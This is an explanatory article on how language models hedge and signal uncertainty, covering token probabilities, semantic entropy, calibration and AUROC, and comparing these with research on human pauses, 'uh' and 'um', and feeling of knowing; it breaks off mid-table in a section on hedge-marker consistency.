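# How language models express uncertainty and delay, compared with human hesitation

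## What hedging, hesitation, confidence and calibration mean

People who are unsure of an answer usually pause, say "um", slow down, or weaken the claim with a word such as "probably". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote, and their output contains many of the same words. Some models also produce long stretches of working, full of "wait" and "hmm", before they answer. A model produces these signs by a different process than a person does, and they may not convey the same information.

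A person who half remembers the year Albania declared independence might, when asked, sit silent for two seconds and then reply, "Um, maybe 1912?" The "maybe" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim. The "um" is a filler, a spoken sound that occupies a delay. The silence and the "um" are both hesitation, an observable delay or break in speech or action, though Clark and Fox Tree (2002) argue that speakers use "um" as a proper word to announce the delay. An ordinary chatbot might reply at once, with no sign of doubt, that Albania declared independence in 1913, which is wrong (the year was 1912). A reasoning model might first write "1913? Wait, that is when the great powers recognised the new state", and then answer "1912". Its signs of doubt are the "wait", a revision marker that appears to signal a second look at a step, and a longer response latency, the time between the request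 and the reply.

Even in people, signs of hesitation are more closely related to feeling unsure than to being wrong. In *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025) asked 50 young adults 40 general-knowledge questions and had them think aloud as they worked towards an answer. More "uh"s and "um"s were associated with lower confidence ratings afterwards, but had no detectable relation to whether the answer was right.

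Chatbots often give wrong answers without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail removed, and 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. That figure is probably somewhat high for ordinary use, because the raters counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" with plain statements, and the researchers told the models to be concise.

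A model can also express doubt in its reasoning and leave it out of its answer. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), researchers asked models about videos that lacked the information needed to answer, then examined about a hundred unsupported answers from each model. In 24% of those from a reasoning version of Qwen, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning but not in its final answer.

### How a model produces text

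A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities. A selection rule then picks one token, and the program adds it to the text and runs the model again, with roughly the same amount of computation each time. A setting called temperature affects which token the rule picks. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable tokens more often.

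Suppose the reply so far is "Albania declared independence in", and the model gives the token "1913" a probability of 0.45, "1912" a probability of 0.40, and other tokens the rest. If the rule picks "1913", the reader sees the same text as if its probability had been 0.99. The procedure doesn't add a "maybe" when the top probabilities are close. A hedge is also made of tokens, so it appears only if the model gives those tokens enough probability at the right place in the sentence, usually before the year.

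Training affects how often that happens. Developers train a base model only to predict text. Instruction tuning is further training that turns a base model into an assistant that follows requests, like the ordinary chatbot in the example. Developers train a reasoning model to write intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. The trace consists of tokens, like the rest of the model's output. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) points out that the reinforcement learning behind such models (training by trial and reward) explicitly rewards a correct answer, not a valid trace. This training therefore doesn't directly reward a model for writing "wait" only when something is in doubt.

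### Internal confidence, expressed confidence and accuracy

A model's internal confidence, expressed confidence and accuracy may not match. Internal confidence is how sure the model is, as measured from its token probabilities or from the agreement among repeated answers, without assuming anything about feelings. Expressed confidence is the level of certainty its output conveys, in words or as a number. Accuracy is whether its answers are right. In the Albania example, the chatbot had an internal confidence of 0.45, worded its answer as a certainty, and was wrong.

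Token probability is the most direct measure of internal confidence, and it works best on multiple-choice questions. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) took the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the largest as the model's confidence. If the four letters have probabilities of 0.50, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the model's answer is A and its confidence is 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63.

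Free-form answers are harder. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it:

$$P(\mathbf{s} \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer $\mathbf{s}$. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.35, so long answers look uncertain merely because they are long. Researchers often correct for this by averaging over the tokens. The average still mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the phrasing, since a model may give one year a high probability but split its probability among many ways to word the sentence.

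Reasoning traces distort token probability in another way. The trace often states the answer before the model gives its final answer, which makes the same tokens very probable. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that in models that answer questions about images, the final answer's probability rose during the trace at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. A high probability at the end may therefore show only that the answer fits the text before it.

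A second way to measure internal confidence is to ask the same question several times and count. Terranova and her co-authors sampled each model ten times per question and used the share of the most common answer, so seven identical choices out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. This needs no access to the probabilities, though it costs ten runs. It also breaks down when the answers are sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as a disagreement. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a remedy called semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed and tested more widely. A second program checks whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question, and puts them in one group if so. The spread over the groups is then

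$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer falls in meaning group $c$. In the simplest version this is just the group's share of the samples. If seven of ten answers mean 1912, two mean 1913 and one means 1908, the entropy is about 0.80 (using natural logarithms). Ten answers with one meaning give 0, and ten different years give about 2.30.

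Low entropy does not guarantee a right answer. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data can repeat it every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not suited to such consistent errors. Some researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity whether an answer will be correct or consistent.

Expressed confidence seems easier to measure, since one can ask the model for a percentage, but the percentages bunch together. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three models. For each model, fewer than 5% of the answers came with a stated confidence below 0.5. A stated percentage also depends partly on the prompt. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation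 Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer lost points. The three results barely correlated. When a model had given a number of 90 or more, it still chose to pass 26.8% of the time.

Researchers have to convert hedge words into numbers before comparing them with accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected model-written answers at several levels of certainty and paid people to rate how confident each one sounded, from 0 to 100. They then trained a small program to predict the average rating, with a typical error of about seven points. The error is this low partly because they discarded ratings far from the average for each level. They also acknowledge that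 a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70%. Terranova and colleagues instead asked raters for a lower and an upper bound, and kept a range for each expression.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores, however they are produced, can be checked for two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high the scores are on average.

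The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. A perfect ECE is zero. Suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and five at 60%, and gets three right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

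The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ten answers above contain six right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 6 pairs, the lower score in 6, and the same score in 12, so the AUROC is (6 + 12/2)/24 = 0.5. This model's 90% answers are no more likely to be right than its 60% answers.

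A small change to the example shows how far the two measures can diverge. The last column of the table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The score depends on both properties, and lower is better.

| Ten answers, six of them right | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 90% (three right), five at 60% (three right) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.285 |
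| All ten at 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| Five at 90% (all right), five at 60% (one right) | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.165 |

The model in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. The model in the third row has the worst ECE of the three, but all four of its wrong answers are among the five it gave 60% confidence, so a user who checked only those five would catch every error.

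Real models show the same split. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the stated and internal confidence of a model that answers questions about images. On clean images, the two looked similar when plotted against accuracy, but stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 and internal confidence had one of 0.92. Stated confidence hardly varied, so it could not be used to identify errors. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found the reverse in a model that forecasts events. A probe and the model's stated probabilities had nearly equal AUROCs (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Events given a stated probability of 0.93 happened only 70% of the time.

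ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, one probe's ECE was 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10 bins on the same 842 questions. Small differences in ECE between studies therefore deserve little weight.

The unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues recorded discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but too few of the wrong answers were hedged. In tests by Farquhar's group, semantic entropy, an internal measure, averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The two studies used different questions and models, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.790 only roughly indicates how much better semantic entropy can identify errors.

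Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. If a model's 90% answers are right 60% of the time, a user or developer can relabel them as 60%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes such a correction to the stated confidence of four models. The correction cut their ECE from between 0.16 and 0.27 to 0.032 or less. Relabelling could not raise their AUROC, which had been between 0.53 and 0.60, because it changes the numbers but not the ranking of the answers.

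## How people hesitate, and what a pause tells a listener

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however close the top probabilities are. People usually take longer when two answers seem about equally good. A widely used explanation is that the brain collects evidence a little at a time and settles on an answer once it has enough, which takes longer when the evidence is weak.

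### Why close decisions take longer

The idea is easiest to state for a choice between two options, such as whether a field of moving dots is drifting left or right. In the drift-diffusion model, a running total of evidence, $X$, starts at zero and changes from moment to moment:

$$dX = a\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The drift $a$ is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer arrives, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $dW$ is a small random step. The person gives the right answer if the total reaches a threshold $+z$ first, and the wrong answer if it reaches $-z$ first. For a total that starts halfway between the thresholds, the formulas in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016) reduce to

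$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2az/\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{z}{a}\tanh\!\left(\frac{az}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Suppose the noise and the threshold are both 1 and time is in seconds. On an easy question with a drift of 2, the person's accuracy is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%, and their mean decision time is 0.5 × tanh(2), or 0.48 seconds. On a hard question with a drift of 0.5, their accuracy is 73% and their mean decision time is 0.92 seconds. The person spends nearly twice as long on the hard question, on average, and gets it wrong more often.

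People can also be more or less careful, which in the model means a higher or lower threshold. The table adds a careful answer to the hard question and a hasty answer to the easy one.

| Case | Drift | Threshold | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| Hard question | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| Hard question, careful | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 s |
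| Easy question, hasty | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.19 s |

The careful answers take sixteen times as long as the hasty ones but are equally accurate, so a listener can't tell from a delay alone how likely an answer is to be right.

A pause becomes more informative when the same person answers many questions with the same degree of care. In the simplest version of the model, right and wrong answers to questions of one difficulty take equally long on average. *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making* explains that errors become slower than right answers when the drift varies from trial to trial. In an equal mix of the easy and hard questions in the first two rows, wrong answers would take 0.90 seconds on average and right answers 0.67, because most errors come from the hard questions, which take longer.

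Experiments on perception fit the two-choice model well. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, report that people judge strong stimuli quickly and accurately, and weak ones more slowly and less accurately. In *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, the times at which people felt they had decided were also earliest for strong motion and latest for weak motion, reliably so in four of five participants. The model applies only loosely to a question about the year Albania declared independence, which has many possible answers and requires a search of memory.

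### Sensing doubt and acting on it

Someone who doesn't know in advance how hard a question is can use the time it takes to answer as a clue. If they settle on an answer quickly, the evidence for it was probably strong. This may be one reason people often feel less sure of slow answers. But Goupil and Aucouturier (2021) point out in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody* that the relation depends on the task, and especially on how far people trade accuracy for speed. They cite two studies in which observers needed first-hand experience of a task to infer another person's confidence from response time.

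Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is sensing how well a decision or a memory search is going, from control, which is using that sense to go on, answer or give up. The drift-diffusion model can produce slow answers without any monitoring, because a weak drift takes longer to reach the threshold. A person who notices that a question is tricky and raises the threshold exercises control. An observer sees a longer delay in both cases.

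People can judge whether they know an answer before they start searching for it. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, participants practised multiplications such as 23 × 27. Before answering each problem, they quickly judged whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to work it out. These judgments depended on how familiar the numbers in the question were, not on familiarity with the answer, so a problem can feel known merely because it looks familiar.

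This early judgment can also end a search at once. Koriat (1995) points out that most people, if asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents, can reply "I have no idea" without trying to remember it. At other times a name is on the tip of the tongue and the person keeps searching. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, examines what produces this feeling of knowing, people's sense that an answer is in memory even though they can't recall it. A strong feeling of knowing is a reason to keep searching, so people may take longer to give up on a question when they know more about it.

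### Signs of doubt in spoken answers

Smith and Clark (1993), in *On the Course of Answering Questions*, asked 25 students 40 questions each in one-to-one conversations to study how the feeling of knowing shows in speech. Every right answer was a single word, so the students had no sentence to plan. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) reports that these students answered 8.83 seconds after the end of the question when they said "um", 2.65 seconds when they said "uh", and 2.23 seconds when they used no filler. The silence after the filler lasted 4.12 seconds for "um" and 1.00 second for "uh". Students apparently had some idea of how long the search would take before they had found the answer. When they were unsure, they also used more rising intonation and more hedges such as "I guess".

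Krahmer and Swerts (2005), in *How Children and Adults Produce and Perceive Uncertainty in Audiovisual Speech*, repeated the procedure with 20 Dutch adults and 40 questions. After answering, each person went through the questions again and rated how sure they were that they would recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings averaged 0.94 for questions they had answered correctly, 0.70 for those they got wrong and 0.43 for those they did not answer. The next table shows how the ratings varied with fillers and noticeable delays.

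| Average feeling of knowing | With filler | Without filler | With delay | Without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker gave an answer | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Speaker gave no answer | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

Speakers who hesitated before answering tended to have a weaker feeling of knowing, while those who hesitated before saying "I don't know" tended to have a stronger one, presumably because people search longer when they think they can find the answer. The figures for non-answers come from only 9 to 12 speakers, so their exact size is uncertain. Speakers who used a filler before an answer were still fairly sure of their answer, at 0.81 on average.

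The same study tested 21 children aged seven and eight. Their delays were as closely related to their ratings as the adults' were (0.74 with a delay, 0.94 without), but their ratings did not differ significantly with fillers (0.85 with a filler, 0.91 without). Perhaps children begin to slow down when in doubt at an earlier age than they learn to mark the delay with an "uh".

In an experiment by Yılmaz and colleagues, disfluency was related to confidence but not to accuracy. The participants, all Turkish speakers, rated their feeling of knowing as soon as they saw a question. They then saw four possible answers, thought aloud, chose one and rated their confidence in it. The researchers counted fillers, repeated words, corrections and silences of more than 200 milliseconds as disfluencies. Silences made up about four-fifths of the total. An increase of one standard deviation in disfluency went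 with a drop of only 0.08 points in confidence on a four-point scale.

Disfluency had no detectable relation to the earlier feeling-of-knowing rating, which seems to conflict with the Dutch results. This may be because the Dutch speakers gave their ratings after hearing themselves answer, while the Turkish speakers gave theirs before they began to talk. Yılmaz and her co-authors suggest that people may treat their own halting speech as evidence that they don't know. The data are correlational, so doubt could also have caused both the disfluency and the low rating.

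Hand gestures had the opposite relation to confidence. Each additional standard deviation of gesturing went with 0.07 points more confidence, and this relation was stronger when speech was more disfluent. People who gestured more were no more accurate. A speaker who gestures while saying "um" may therefore feel, and perhaps seem, surer than the "um" alone would suggest.

### What "uh" and "um" announce

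Clark and Fox Tree argue that speakers choose to say fillers, rather than producing them involuntarily when they have trouble speaking. In their account, "uh" and "um" are English words with different meanings. Speakers use "uh" to announce that they expect a minor delay, and "um" to announce that they expect a major one. Listeners infer doubt from the situation, by asking why the speaker would need a delay at that moment, because doubt is not part of either word's meaning.

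Their main evidence comes from the London–Lund corpus, transcripts of 50 conversations recorded between 1961 and 1976, mostly among British academics. The speakers they analysed, who did not know they were being recorded, produced 3,904 fillers. A further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29%. The average pause was 0.68 units after "um" and 0.25 after "uh".

The transcribers judged these pauses by ear against each speaker's rhythm, counting one stressed beat as 1 unit and a brief pause as 0.5. *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, Clark and Fox Tree's reply to critics, mentions a study in which a beat averaged 420 milliseconds. At that rate the two averages would be about 0.29 and 0.11 seconds, far shorter than the silences in the question-answering experiment. In a separate set of recordings, in which 20 people retold a film, the transcribers measured pauses in seconds. These averaged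 0.80 seconds after "um" and 0.52 after "uh", but the difference was not statistically significant.

The London–Lund averages also combine how often a pause occurs with how long it lasts. An average of 0.25 is below the shortest pause the transcribers could mark, so the averages must count fillers with no pause as zero. Dividing each average by the share of fillers followed by a delay gives very rough pause lengths of 1.1 units for "um" and 0.9 for "uh". Much of the difference between the two therefore seems to come from how often a pause follows.

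O'Connell and Kowal (2005), in *Uh and Um Revisited*, reached a more negative conclusion from six media interviews with Hillary Clinton, which they measured with acoustic software. Most of the fillers had no silent pause after them, the pauses after "um" were too short to count as major, and the pause lengths after the two fillers overlapped almost entirely. They concluded that "uh" and "um" cannot signal an upcoming delay, let alone whether it will be short or long. Liberman (2014) quotes their findings in *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?*.

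Clark and Fox Tree replied that the filler itself is part of the delay, and that "um" takes longer to say than "uh". They reanalysed the published Clinton data and found an average silence of 420 milliseconds after "um" and 340 after "uh". The difference was statistically significant, but 80 milliseconds would do little to help a listener predict how long a particular silence will last. The interviews are also a narrow sample, because one practised public speaker produced about 90% of the fillers.

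Liberman tested the claim on Switchboard, a large collection of American telephone conversations with about 90,000 fillers. Silence followed "um" 74% of the time and "uh" 49% of the time, which agrees with Clark and Fox Tree. But the silences had almost the same distribution of lengths after both words. Clark and Fox Tree objected that Liberman had combined silences within clauses, which are disruptive, with silences between clauses, where people normally pause. In the London–Lund conversations, "um" preceded about 4% of the shortest silences within clauses and 21% of the longest, while "uh" preceded 4% and 10%. More than two-thirds of those longest silences came without either filler.

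There is therefore strong evidence of a difference in how often silence follows. The evidence of a difference in its length is weaker and depends on the position in the sentence. Whether speakers mean to inform anyone is a separate question. Clark and Fox Tree point out that people join "uh" to the word before it, as in "thee-yuh" for "the, uh", which requires planning the two together, but speakers can plan a sound without intending it as a signal. According to an abstract that Liberman quotes, Finlayson and Corley (2012) found that people were no more disfluent in dialogue than in monologue. Yılmaz and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between speakers who could see their listener and speakers who could not, although the listener stayed silent throughout.

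### How listeners judge a speaker's doubt

Listeners can use a hesitation whether or not the speaker intended it. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) repeated Smith and Clark's experiment, then played the recorded replies to other people and asked them to judge how much the speaker knew. They call this judgment the feeling of another's knowing. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came late or with rising intonation, but when the speaker gave no answer, a longer delay led to higher ratings. Delay is related to speakers' feelings about their own knowledge in the same way.

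Those replies differed in other ways too, so Brennan and Williams edited recordings to give each a latency of one or five seconds. The longer latency lowered ratings for answers and raised them for non-answers, which shows that the delay itself affected the judgments. A filler had the same two effects compared with a silent pause. The choice between "um" and "uh" made no detectable difference, so listeners did not seem to use the contrast that Clark and Fox Tree propose.

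Krahmer and Swerts tested how well adults can judge whether a speaker is sure of an answer. They showed judges video clips of answers from adults, half given with a high feeling of knowing and half with a low one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' average ratings were 0.79 for the sure answers and 0.32 for the unsure ones. For child speakers, the averages were closer, at 0.70 and 0.44. The clips came from the extremes of each speaker's range and included faces as well as voices, so judgments of ordinary speech are probably less accurate.

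Besides signalling doubt, a filler can lead a listener to expect something new. In Barr's *Trouble in Mind*, 18 speakers described abstract shapes. They began 44 of 100 descriptions of new shapes with "um", but only 18 of 104 descriptions of shapes they had described before. In a second experiment, listeners picked out new shapes 308 milliseconds faster after an "um" and a pause than after a noise such as a cough, apparently because they had learned to expect something hard to describe. "Uh" had no such effect.

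### What pitch and loudness reveal

Most of these studies involve an audience, so speakers may have been managing the impression they made. Goupil and Aucouturier instead tested 40 people sitting alone. A made-up word appeared on a screen for 16 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern that made it harder to see. Each participant chose between two similar words, said the choice aloud and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Because the researchers knew whether each spoken word was right, they could separate the effect of being right from the effect of feeling sure.

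Accuracy and confidence were related to the voice in different ways. When accuracy, confidence and visibility were included in the same statistical analysis, loudness was related to accuracy but not significantly to confidence, while the length of the spoken word was related only to confidence. Pitch was related to both early in the word, but only to confidence towards the end. It tended to rise and then fall when speakers were confident, and to fall and then rise when they were doubtful.

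The voice therefore carried some information about accuracy that was missing from the speakers' own ratings. Even among answers given with full confidence, a computer program could classify the speaker as right or wrong with a score of about 60%, only modestly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The result comes from single made-up words in a difficult visual task, and it doesn't show that human listeners can hear the difference.

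Goupil and Aucouturier found that confident words lasted slightly longer than doubtful ones, whereas earlier work had found that confident people speak faster. They suggest that the time pressure in their task may explain the difference. Speaking rate, like response latency, seems to indicate confidence only when the listener knows the circumstances.

### Other reasons for a pause

Many pauses have little to do with whether a claim is true. Speakers in the London–Lund conversations paused to find a word, to correct a name they had got wrong, or to choose between vermouth, whisky and wine. One speaker broke off twice while describing a feeling of hollowness, unsure of the wording but not of the feeling, and then admitted, "can't find the word".

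Planning a sentence also takes time. Clark and Fox Tree counted fillers by their position in the intonation unit, a stretch of speech with a single melody. They found 43 fillers per 1,000 opportunities at the start of a unit, where speakers have the most to plan, 27 after the first word, and 13 later on. A person explaining something they know perfectly well will therefore still produce some fillers because the explanation is long.

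Fillers also help people take turns. An old proposal is that speakers use them to keep their turn while they think. Speakers can also use them to give the turn away. An applicant at the end of an interview said that she now had to see "the u:h", and the interviewer finished the sentence for her by naming the tutor to women students and the secretary. Clark and Fox Tree argue that neither use can be the basic meaning, partly because people say "uh" and "um" in much the same way in monologues, where there is no turn to keep or give away.

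People also delay to be polite. Someone who replies "Um, I'm afraid I can't" to an invitation may have been certain of the answer before the question ended.

How often people use fillers also depends on habit. Among the 65 London–Lund speakers with more than 1,000 words each, filler rates ranged from 1.2 to 88.5 per 1,000 words, with a median of 17.3. Whether ten fillers in 1,000 words is unusually hesitant or unusually fluent depends on the speaker, so a listener who has just met someone can easily misjudge what an "um" means.

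## Whether a model's hedges match its internal confidence

A reader who doesn't know a model's habits can misjudge its "probably", just as a listener can misjudge an "um" from an unfamiliar speaker. The model may write "probably" only when it gives two answers similar probabilities, or it may write it in nearly every reply. Researchers can check by measuring the model's internal confidence in an answer and comparing it with how confident the wording sounds. They call a hedge faithful when the wording matches the internal confidence.

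### Checking a single answer

Suppose a model replies, "Albania probably declared independence in 1912." A researcher first uses people's ratings to convert the wording into a number, say 0.7. The researcher then asks the model the same question ten more times and counts how many replies contradict the first one. If four do, the model's internal confidence is 0.6, only 0.1 away from the rating, so the hedge is fairly faithful. If nine do, internal confidence is 0.1 and "probably" expresses far too much confidence. If none do, internal confidence is 1.0 and "probably" expresses too little. After repeating this for hundreds of questions, the researcher can average the gaps or calculate how closely the two scores correlate.

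Yona, Aharoni and Geva posed the problem in this form in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). Tao and colleagues report that, in that study, hedges failed to match the agreement among a model's repeated answers, whatever the prompt. In a follow-up, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), Yona, Geva and Matias explain that if the wording were faithful, "I am confident" would tell a user that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one.

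A faithful answer can still be wrong. If the model gives 1913 in every run, an unhedged "1913" is faithful but false. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. They would reserve "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence and treat a suitably hedged error as a guess for the user to check. This definition changes which errors count as failures without changing how many answers are wrong.

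The result also depends on how researchers score the wording. The 2024 study had a language model rate how decisive each sentence was. Tao and his co-authors object that the study validated this method on only 18 phrases, such as "almost certain" and "about even". When they reran the method with GPT-5, its scores typically differed from the average human rating by about 17 points out of 100, compared with about seven for their own program. The comparison somewhat favours their program because they trained it on ratings from the same survey.

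Researchers also differ in what they collect. Some ask an ordinary question and score any hedges in the answer, while others tell the model to hedge when it is unsure. Terranova and colleagues had models give an answer on one line and a hedge on the next. Other studies use the term "linguistic confidence" for a number the model writes after its answer. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

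### Why averages can agree when single answers do not

A model may sound more confident on easy topics than on hard ones even if its wording gives no information about a particular answer. In the made-up example below, a model answers four geography questions and four law questions.

| Question | Internal confidence | Expressed confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Geography 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Geography 2 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
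| Geography 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Geography 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| **Geography average** | **0.85** | **0.85** |
| Law 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Law 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Law 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Law 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| **Law average** | **0.55** | **0.55** |

The averages match exactly. Across all eight questions, the correlation between the two columns is 0.79, where 1 means the two scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Within each topic, however, the correlation is zero, so a user with four geography answers could not tell from the wording which of them the model was likely to change.

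*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 16 base and 14 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of the ten tasks had a fixed set of possible answers. These included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, picking the funniest misspelling of a film title, and answering general-knowledge questions. The models gave an answer and then a score from 0 (no belief in it) to 10 (full confidence), so the study concerns stated numbers, not hedge words. Base models first saw two worked examples, in one of two prompts, and tuned models received the format as an instruction. The researchers measured internal confidence as the rescaled token probability of the chosen answer.

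They first averaged both scores for each combination of model, task and prompt. The correlation across these averages was 0.48. But tuned models tended to have higher averages on both scores than base models, and that difference can produce an overall correlation even if there is none within either group. When the researchers analyzed the groups separately, the correlation was 0.26 for base models and almost zero (−0.005) for tuned ones.

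They then compared single answers within each combination. The correlation averaged 0.135, so differences in one score accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the other. The average was 0.118 for base models and 0.172 for tuned models, a difference that was not statistically significant. Base models had the stronger relation between averages but no advantage on single answers, which matter most to someone deciding whether to trust a reply.

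A likely reason for the weak relation is that the scores bunch together. A tuned model often has an internal confidence close to 1 and a stated score near the top of the scale for nearly all its answers, which leaves few differences to compare. Zhang and colleagues found that models with more varied stated scores tended to have higher correlations, but also larger gaps between the two scores. This is possible because stated scores can rise and fall with internal confidence and still all be too high. Tuned models had a larger average calibration error than base models (0.287 against 0.191), though their correlation was no lower.

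On the task with the funny misspellings, the model's stated scores followed its token probabilities well, but its accuracy was relatively low. A match with internal confidence therefore doesn't show that an answer is right. Zhang and her co-authors suggest that the scores and the probabilities may both have depended on how familiar a spelling looked, even when the model chose the wrong one.

Prompts changed the numbers more easily than they improved the match between the models' hedges and their internal confidence. With three models, the researchers began the prompt with a short remark that praised the model, criticised it, or was irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

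| Remark before the question | Average stated score (0–10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Even criticism made the models state higher confidence. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer had no significant effect on either column, so the models could not read off their own probabilities on request.

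A weak confidence signal can still help when a program combines many answers. In a small test, the researchers drew 16 answers per question from another model, GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence score raised this to 78.3%. The scores did not need to be calibrated for this, only somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

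### Whether a model uses its own hedges consistently

Comparing hedges with human ratings assumes that a model uses "perhaps" to express the same level of confidence as people do. A model might instead write "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence is high. This would mislead a newcomer, but someone who knew the pattern could still infer the model's confidence from its hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests whether such an inference is possible.

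They call a hedge an epistemic marker, and define its marker internal confidence, or MIC, as the average internal confidence of the sentences in which it appears:

$$\mathrm{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \mathrm{conf}(s_j)$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_S$ are the sentences containing marker $E$ in one model's answers to one set of questions. The confidence of a sentence, $\mathrm{conf}(s_j)$, is the share of additional answers to the same question that do not contradict it. The calculation uses no human ratings. If a model writes "probably" in four sentences with confidences of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the MIC of "probably" is their mean, 0.7.

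The researchers ran 13 models on 11 sets of questions, instructing them to answer briefly and use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain. They kept markers that occurred at least ten times and treated the absence of a hedge as a marker of its own. They then used seven measures to assess how stable the MIC values are and what they vary with.

| Measure | What it compares | Range across the 13 models |
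|---|---|---|
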